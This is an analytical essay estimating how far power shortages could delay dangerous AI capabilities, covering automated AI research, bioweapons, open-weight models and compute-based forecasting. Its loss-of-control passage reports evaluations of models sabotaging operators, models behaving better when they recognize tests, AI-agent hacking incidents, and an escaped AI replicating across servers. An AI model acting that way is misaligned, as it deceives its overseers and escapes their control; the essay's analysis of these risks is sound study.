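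If the employees are roughly right, something other than their own speed is holding back progress, and compute for experiments is an obvious candidate. But METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute for training or experiments would stop further progress in the next 12 months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes this finding and METR's warning that it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times. If METR is right, a shortage of electricity will not stop Anthropic's progress before late 2027.

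Outsiders cannot check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks.

Naam cites a rival explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute does not settle whether they are right, because Anthropic also spends money on experiments and on running its agents, and both need power. If they are right, electricity matters more, because a power shortage that slowed this spending would also reduce the acceleration.

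OpenAI researchers said in a survey that they would give up 30% of their team's compute (the median answer) to keep the best coding agents for three months. By their estimate, a shortage that cut research compute by 30% would hurt about as much as losing the agents. This is only a survey result, and the figure may be different now that the agents have improved.

#### How developers and METR classify the risk

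In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's May review (2026) of the previous report, from February, was more critical. It objected that a survey of employees was weak evidence about the overall risk and that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it.

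Anthropic's estimates have risen since. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, put the speedup at 1.5 times or more about six weeks before METR's report. Ajeya Cotra of METR reads Anthropic's safety policy to mean that the company has already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

This capability is still growing, and a power shortage could slow that growth. But a shortage cannot prevent the first stage, in which AI makes human researchers considerably faster, because Anthropic and OpenAI have already reached it with the electricity they use today.

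### Biological weapons

In 2025 developers began to treat biological risk as a current problem. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help novices make weapons of mass destruction. In July OpenAI classified its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. The company called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

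These decisions show that the developers could no longer demonstrate their models were safe without extra protection. They do not prove that a novice could succeed with a model's help, because growing a pathogen takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and a model's explanations may not make up for a lack of laboratory experience.

The models that prompted the new safeguards came out before any site had reached 1 GW. A power shortage might still delay later models that are better at guiding someone through the laboratory work or at designing new pathogens. Nobody has published how much compute either ability would need.

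### Loss of control

Evaluators have so far judged the models they examined unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on their own. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its operators' work, and thought it presented its evidence clearly for the most part. According to a summary by the research aggregator PulseAugur, METR considered the risk low but wanted deeper analysis, partly because a model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested.

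Since then, agents have been involved in real attacks. The Indian Express mentions several high-profile hacking incidents driven by AI agents in 2026. One in July involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and METR investigated how the agents had behaved. OpenAI reports that its researchers moved toward safety work faster after the incident. Agents can evidently carry out at least some harmful actions with the power available now. It is much less clear whether an agent could keep operating for long after its owners tried to stop it.

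People who worry about extreme outcomes disagree about how close they are. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a rough consensus among them that such risks are probably a few years away. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, sees "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. If Christiano is right, delays in building power plants can't reduce that risk, because most of the chips and electricity AI will use in that time are already in place.

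### How quickly open models catch up

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Once it is public, the developer cannot withdraw it or stop users from removing its safeguards. The best open models come from China. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, which is a reasonable guide to how far these models lag. In late 2025 Epoch AI compared open and closed models from all countries and found an average lag of about three months. Both figures describe general ability, so the lag in a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

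Running an open model takes very little power. Kimi K2.6 is about 500 GB and fits in the memory of eight H100 chips. Each chip and its share of other equipment draws about 1.5 kW, so all eight need about 12 kW, roughly as much as five electric kettles. Many universities, companies and criminal groups could supply that much electricity.

Large projects are harder at this scale but still possible. One such server would take almost ten months to use the 84 megawatt-hours estimated for the HAWK attack, while 100 servers would take about three days. These times assume an open model that is as good as Mythos Preview and runs as efficiently. A group could also rent the servers, which would avoid dealing with a power company.

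A developer may need hundreds of megawatts to create a dangerous capability, but several months later someone else may be able to use it on a few kilowatts. Once an open model has the capability, a small group needs so little power to run it that a shortage would hardly affect them. Limits on electricity can therefore delay such use only by slowing the developers who train the models.

### How much AI work 1 GW supports

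The IEA estimates that a request to an AI agent that uses reasoning takes about 50 watt-hours, more than 80 times as much as a simple chatbot reply. At that rate,

1 GW for one hour ÷ 50 watt-hours = 1,000,000,000 ÷ 50 = 20 million requests

One gigawatt could therefore handle 20 million agent requests an hour, or 480 million a day, at an average of 50 watt-hours each. Long projects use far more. If the upper estimate of 84 megawatt-hours is right, the HAWK attack used as much electricity as 1.7 million average requests.

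In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at the company's public prices, and one in ten used $23,000 or more. As for HAWK, the table converts these amounts to power by assuming that 7% of the price pays for electricity. The power figures in the last three rows are probably too high, because public prices usually include a profit. If so, 1 GW would support more than the table shows.

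| Type of use | Electricity | What 1 GW supports |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies | 0.6 Wh each | 1.7 billion an hour |
| Agent requests with reasoning | 50 Wh each | 20 million an hour |
| Projects like the HAWK attack | Up to 1.4 MW each for 60 hours | About 700 at once |
| Median OpenAI researcher's agents | Up to 84 kW each | About 12,000 researchers |
| Heavy OpenAI user's agents (90th percentile) | Up to 800 kW each | About 1,250 researchers |

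#### Harms that need only a few copies

Someone seeking help with a biological weapon might make a few hundred requests. Even at 50 watt-hours each, 500 requests would take 25 kilowatt-hours, a little less than an average American home uses in a day. No realistic power shortage would prevent this. A shortage would raise the price of compute, but paying several times as much for 500 requests is unlikely to deter someone planning mass murder.

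A shortage that doubled the price of AI would also make an attack on one important target more expensive, but not unaffordable. An attacker needs only one serious flaw, and many criminal groups and any government can afford $100,000.

Scarce electricity could even make defense harder by making compute more expensive. Defenders have to look for flaws in all the software they depend on, while attackers can choose a single program, so the expense would hinder defenders more. Defenders are also constrained by how much of AI's output people can check. Software maintainers already struggle to check the flaws AI reports, and Anthropic expects researchers to have the same problem with what AI finds in cryptography.

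#### Harms that need many copies

Automated AI research depends much more on power, because it needs many agents working at once. If 1,000 researchers each used agents at OpenAI's median rate, the agents would draw up to 84 MW. Median use rose by 62% in one month. Five more months of growth at that rate would multiply it by 11 and raise the total to more than 900 MW, unless each agent used less power. These figures leave out the compute that most agents would also need for their own experiments.

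A power shortage could therefore slow the change from AI that assists human researchers to AI that does most of the research. The size of the slowdown depends partly on how much compute a company moves from its customers to research, and a company that thought automated research was about to succeed would have a strong reason to move a lot.

Cyberattacks on thousands of organizations at once would also need many copies, as would an escaped AI system that tried to overpower people by outnumbering them. A single copy could run on one 12 kW server, but a million copies that each needed a server would require 12 GW, several times the power of the largest site today. One server can work on hundreds of requests at the same time, though, and if each ran 100 copies, a million would need only 120 MW. A large data center could easily supply that much power, but it would be hard to use in secret, so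 the owners would have a chance to notice and shut the copies down.

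## Models that turn slower compute growth into later dates

To estimate how long a power shortage would delay a capability, forecasters need a rule that connects growth in compute to growth in ability. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker published one in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (November 2025). They measure ability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, and conclude that if compute grows half as fast, time horizons will grow half as fast. A slowdown in compute could then cause delays of several years. Their conclusion depends on the disputed assumption that algorithms improve only as fast as developers can run more experiments.

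### From compute to time horizon

In the model, the time horizon (Y) depends on effective compute, which is training compute (C) multiplied by the quality of the algorithms (A):

Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. Algorithms improve as developers run experiments, which use experimental compute (E):

yearly change in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find as algorithms get better. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If E^λ is growing faster than A^β, algorithmic progress speeds up until both grow at the same rate. From then on,

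growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

Growth here means the yearly increase in a quantity's natural logarithm, so a quantity that triples every year has a growth of ln 3, or about 1.1. Because compute is growing quickly, the growth of algorithms gets halfway to its steady rate within months.

The time horizon grows with both training compute and algorithms:

growth of Y = s × (growth of C + growth of A)

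Here s is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more effective compute. If a developer always divides its R&D compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and E both grow as fast as the total, and

growth of Y = s × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of R&D compute

The value of s could change as models improve. But time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which is possible in this model only if s stayed constant. With s constant, the whole multiplier is constant too, and time horizons grow in proportion to compute.

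Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate that s is about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute with the same algorithms makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. They cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI, which makes the multiplier about 0.9. OpenAI's compute and time horizons have grown at nearly the same rate, which implies a multiplier close to 1.

The basic model leaves out researchers, but including human staff changes the result only slightly. If OpenAI's workforce kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would slow the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Including AI researchers that could speed up algorithmic progress on the same hardware would change the result much more, and the paper states that its forecasts apply only until AI starts doing this.

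### The test and the forecast

If s is constant, then among models built with the same algorithms, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope for every model family. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker checked this with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores and fitted a single slope to all 30 data points. This shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation (R²) within each combination of family and benchmark.

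The largest models fell a little below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the biggest model with too little for its size. When the researchers replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss, R² rose to 0.949.

This is reasonable evidence that time horizons rise steadily with training compute, although it comes from only two model families. It doesn't show that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, because the test compares models with the same algorithms. That half of the forecasting model rests on theory and the historical trend.

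The researchers based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information. They assumed that spending would then keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate and that FLOP per dollar would improve as before. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. In the forecast, this slowdown delays the date when models can complete one-month tasks with 50% success from 2029 to 2033. For 80% success, the delay is seven years.

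Stricter milestones are delayed more because models reach them later. A model's 80% time horizon is always shorter than its 50% time horizon, so it has further to grow when compute growth slows. The delays also get longer if extra compute brings diminishing returns, as the slight bend in the Llama and Qwen data might indicate. With a curve that allows for this, models reach 50% success on one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

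These estimates don't isolate the delay from electricity, because OpenAI's projections reflect everything that affects its spending. They also measure the delay against a trend that could not have lasted much longer, since AI's power use can't keep doubling every year far into the 2030s. Some of the delay would therefore occur on any realistic path.

### Time horizons have since grown faster

Time horizons doubled every seven months in the data behind the model, but METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months. A month of work is about 167 hours, so models would need 2.6 more doublings from today's 27 hours to reach it, which would take until about September 2027. That is earlier than the date the model gives even without a slowdown in compute growth.

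The faster growth is hard to explain with compute alone. Doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, so with a multiplier of about 1, compute would also have to grow about tenfold a year. According to The Indian Express, METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration.

Total compute might explain part of the change. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and that chips provide 49% more computing per dollar each year, so Anthropic's compute would be growing about sixfold a year. In the model, that growth would make time horizons double every 4.7 months. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year, which would give a doubling time of 5.6 months. Both companies' spending includes compute that serves customers, so their R&D compute may be growing at a different rate.

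Better training methods are another likely cause. In *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd dates the faster trend to 2024, when developers began using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. Todd defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people.

AI's own contribution to research would be a more serious problem for the model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to the use of AI but considers that number very uncertain. METR also thinks progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. If the 80% estimate is right, research labor can substantially speed up algorithmic progress, which the model doesn't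 account for.

Slower compute growth could still slow the growth of time horizons, as the model predicts, perhaps with a larger multiplier than before. Nobody has been able to observe this yet, because the leading developers' compute is still growing quickly.

### Can AI speed up research without more hardware?

The main alternative to the model is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems find better algorithms, use them to build better AI researchers, and so accelerate progress on the same chips. A power shortage might then do little to delay dangerous capabilities, because developers would no longer depend on new data centers.

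*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes when progress would accelerate after AI fully automates AI research. Each improvement adds to the AI research workforce but also makes the next improvement harder to find. The balance between these effects is called the returns to research effort, or r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times as fast in about a year and a half.

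A lack of compute for experiments could slow progress, because a million AI researchers with too few chips might spend most of their time waiting.

#### How much extra labor could achieve

Economists describe how well labor can replace another input with a number called ρ. If ρ is zero or higher, enough labor can push progress to any speed. If it is negative, there is a ceiling, however many researchers there are and however clever they become. When labor and compute have equal weight in the formula,

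fastest possible progress = 2^(1 ÷ |ρ|) × today's pace

| ρ | Fastest algorithmic progress with today's compute |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's pace |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | No ceiling |

Most estimates of ρ from other industries lie between −1.2 and −0.15. For American manufacturing, ρ is about −0.4, a value that would limit AI research to about six times its present pace. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that AI research is less constrained than a factory and that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

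Davidson argues that research depends on the number of experiments, which can rise even when compute doesn't. If algorithms become twice as efficient, developers can run twice as many experiments with models of the same ability. Skeptics reply that the useful experiments are nearly as large as the leading training runs, and that these experiments don't come to need less compute because the training runs grow too. Davidson answers that over the past decade the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer such experiments were possible, but algorithms kept improving.

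That history is weaker evidence than it seems, because the number of researchers also grew rapidly, which may have made up for the missing experiments. It does suggest that a shortage of large experiments need not stop progress. Davidson adds that better researchers can get more from each experiment. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Economic estimates of ρ leave out this effect because they are based on changes in the number of workers, not their ability. Davidson seems to give the most weight to the point that developers need only one route to better AI that avoids compute-heavy experiments. For example, they might learn enough from small experiments or improve the software that lets a model work as an agent.

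Davidson tentatively gives a 10 to 40% chance that AI could increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Smaller accelerations are more likely. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate that an intelligence explosion has about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten.

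#### An attempt to measure it

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labor and compute. This is above 1 if the two can readily replace each other and below 1 if each is of little use without more of the other. They compared how much research compute OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek each used per employee between 2014 and 2024 with the relative cost of compute and labor.

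Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from the same data, depending on how they measured compute. When they counted raw compute, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor (σ) was 2.58, so labor could easily replace compute. This was because companies used far more computing per employee as it became much cheaper relative to wages. They then counted how many experiments the size of a leading training run companies could do with that compute. The price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages because leading models had grown so large. On this measure σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

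The study can't settle which answer is right. It has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Because companies rarely publish how they use their compute, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. Epoch AI's estimates suggest the reverse, with final training runs taking only a small share of R&D compute. If the true ratio stayed constant, getting it wrong would have little effect on the results, but if it changed much over the decade, the estimate based on large experiments could be badly wrong.

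Whitfill co-wrote both this study and the time horizon model, which assumes an answer that the study could not establish. A year later, Chan and colleagues still described the evidence on compute as mixed. They report that a software intelligence explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must. Some newer models don't address the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers only when AI can replace human researchers, and explicitly excludes shortages of compute for training and experiments.

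A power shortage would restrict AI research in more than one way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates the compute used to run experiments, run AI researchers, and train the next model. A developer with a fixed electricity supply has to take power from one of these uses to give more to another. Running AI researchers is probably the easiest of the three to power. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's present compute could support the equivalent of at least several million expert researchers.

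Even at ρ = −1, the most pessimistic value in the table, enough AI labor could double the pace of algorithmic progress with no extra compute. That would make up for a power shortage that had halved the pace. But the same labor would also help a developer with unlimited power, so the shortage would still cause some delay.

### A worked example: one year of human work

The example below estimates, as an illustration rather than a forecast, how long a power limit would delay models reaching a time horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly one person's work in a year. Starting from 27 hours, the time horizon must grow 74-fold, or double 6.2 times. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 22 months if nothing slows it down.

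Suppose that compute would normally grow 3.3-fold a year, like the computing capacity of the largest data centers, and that hardware efficiency rises 1.4-fold. If the power available to AI stopped growing, compute would still grow 1.4-fold a year as operators replaced their old chips. The delay is then

delay = normal time × (normal growth ÷ slower growth − 1)

Suppose compute growth slows from 3.3-fold to 1.4-fold a year. If algorithms improve only in proportion to compute, the logarithmic growth rate of effective compute falls by a factor of about 3.5 (ln 3.3 / ln 1.4), and the 22 months stretch to 6.6 years, a delay of about 4.8 years. If algorithms instead improve sixfold every year regardless of compute, the rate falls by a factor of only 1.4 (ln (3.3 × 6) / ln (1.4 × 6)), and the delay is nine months.

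| How algorithms improve | Delay if power stops growing | Delay if power grows 1.25 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to compute | 4.8 years | 2.1 years |
| 3 times a year, independently | 13 months | 9 months |
| 6 times a year, independently | 9 months | 6 months |

The last column uses the IEA's expected growth rate for AI's electricity use until 2030. It is the more realistic of the two, because nothing in the construction records resembles a complete halt. The independent rates of three and six times a year are the central estimates of past algorithmic progress.

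The actual delay probably lies between the first row and the other two, because developers use both compute and labor to find better algorithms. If a complete halt in power growth also halved the rate of algorithmic progress, assumed to be three to six times a year, the delay would be 2.7 to 3 years.

A ten-year delay would require growth more than six times slower than normal. Even if algorithmic progress depended entirely on compute, compute growth would have to slow to about 21% a year. Better chips alone provide more growth than that with a fixed power supply, so the power available to AI would have to shrink by about 14% a year. If algorithms improve threefold or sixfold a year independently of compute, no power limit could cause a ten-year delay in this example, because even if compute stopped growing, the delay would be only 24 or 15 months, respectively.

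### Where the example could be wrong

The example assumes that the halt begins immediately, operators replace all their old chips as better ones appear, developers keep using their compute in the same way, and the trend in time horizons continues. The table changes one assumption at a time, with power frozen in every row.

| Change to the example | Delay if algorithms depend on compute | Delay if they improve 6 or 3 times a year |
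|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 years | 9 or 13 months |
| Power stops growing a year from now | 2.2 years | 4 or 6 months |
| The developer doubles the share of its compute used for R&D | 2.7 years | 5 or 8 months |
| Operators replace chips slowly, so compute grows 1.2 times a year | 10.3 years | 11 or 18 months |
| Operators replace no chips, so compute doesn't grow | Never arrives | 15 or 24 months |
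| Time horizons normally double every 7 months | 9.2 years | 18 or 26 months |
| Models start from 2.7 hours instead of 27 | 7.3 years | 14 or 21 months |

A halt would more realistically start later, because many of the sites due to open in the next year already have buildings, permits and power equipment. By the time it began, models would be more than halfway to 2,000 hours.

Moving compute from customers to research saves a developer more time during a shortage than it normally would. Developers normally take about seven months to double their R&D compute. With power frozen, doubling it through better chips would take two years, so a developer that could double research's share of its compute at once would gain two years. It can't do this repeatedly, and it would lose revenue from customers.

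The assumption that companies will replace old chips could cause the largest error in the estimated delay if it is wrong. A company that is short of power has a strong reason to replace them, since each new chip does more computing with the same electricity, but it needs money and a supply of new chips. If chips were scarce as well as power, companies might keep their old hardware running. The delay could then exceed ten years if progress in algorithms also depended wholly on compute, and the chip shortage would cause much of that delay.

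The last two rows concern time horizons. If the doubling time returned to the older seven months, every delay would be about twice as long, because models would spend more time under the power limit. The starting point also matters, because OpenAI's agents complete about half of its real research tasks only when those tasks are roughly a tenth as long as the METR tasks they complete at the same rate. Naam argues that this gap is widening and that OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. If so, even the last row has models reaching 2,000 hours of real work too early, and the delay would be longer.

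The trend could also speed up. Todd notes that some forecasters expect a model that has mastered month-long tasks to have most of the skills it needs for year-long ones. AI's growing contribution to research could have a similar effect. Either would shorten both the wait for a capability and the delay caused by slower compute growth.

It is also unclear how dangerous an AI with a 2,000-hour time horizon would be. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead once used time horizons to forecast when AI would fully automate coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because nobody knows which time horizon would be long enough, or whether any would. Helping with biological weapons may require a much shorter time horizon, and running a whole research program may require more than the ability to finish long, well-defined tasks.

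### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, to which all three belong, moved its dates much earlier in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human researchers, even if those researchers were the best in the world. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

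They used several methods, which gave these dates for the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgment about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only results that match METR's estimate for Anthropic | February 2027 |

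The first three methods extend recent trends in AI capabilities, so they assume that power and chips will allow those trends to continue. The full model includes compute, and Todd reports that the group expects compute growth to slow gradually. According to 一色's Japanese trade article *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the December 2025 version allows for power shortages, data center delays and limited chip supply.

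That version of the model put fully automated coding in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. Kokotajlo himself expected automated coding sooner, in late 2029, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his estimate to mid-2028. By November he thought even a superhuman researcher, a more demanding milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. Within a year, then, evidence about AI's abilities led Kokotajlo to move his dates at least two years earlier, a larger shift than most of the power delays in the worked example.

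If the group is right about 2027, a power shortage has little time to cause much delay, because most of the data centers that will train and run such a system are already operating or under construction. Other forecasters think 2027 is too early. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on the blog thezvi, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%. It adds that it would be surprising "but not shocking" if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

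### Soon, or much later

Todd pays more attention to physical limits, and argues that advanced AI will probably arrive by about 2030 or else take much longer. Progress has been fast because developers have rapidly increased both compute and the number of researchers. Total AI compute is growing about threefold a year, and OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in early 2025. Neither compute nor the research workforce can keep growing that quickly for long. If AI can't take over much of the research before growth slows, each later year will bring less progress and a smaller chance of a breakthrough.

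Electricity is one of the limits. Todd estimates that at recent rates of chip sales, AI chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, and that increasing this tenfold by 2030 would take 40% or more. Building that many power plants would be difficult, but Todd thinks it might be possible if AI earned trillions of dollars, because developers could then pay two or three times as much for power.

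Todd considers chips a bigger problem. AI already uses around half of TSMC's most advanced capacity, so it can't keep growing by taking capacity away from phones. Further growth will depend on new fabs and the machines ASML makes for them. Todd thinks those machines might limit growth in chip production to 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, compute would grow by about 50% a year, and two years' worth of recent progress would take three to five years. If growth in the research workforce also slowed sharply, it would take five to seven.

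In the worked example, the delay depends heavily on when compute growth slows. Suppose growth fell from 3.3x to 1.5x a year at the end of 2028. Models would already have reached a 2,000-hour time horizon that autumn, so that milestone would not be delayed. A capability that needed twice as many doublings would arrive about three years late if algorithmic progress depended on compute, or seven to ten months late if algorithms improved independently at 6x or 3x a year.

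Very roughly, Todd gives a 40% chance that AI will have transformative effects within the next few years, a 30% chance that this will happen more slowly but before 2036, and a 30% chance of other outcomes, including decades of more ordinary progress. Todd says these numbers can move by 25 percentage points from day to day. An electricity shortage would have the most time to matter in the slower outcomes.
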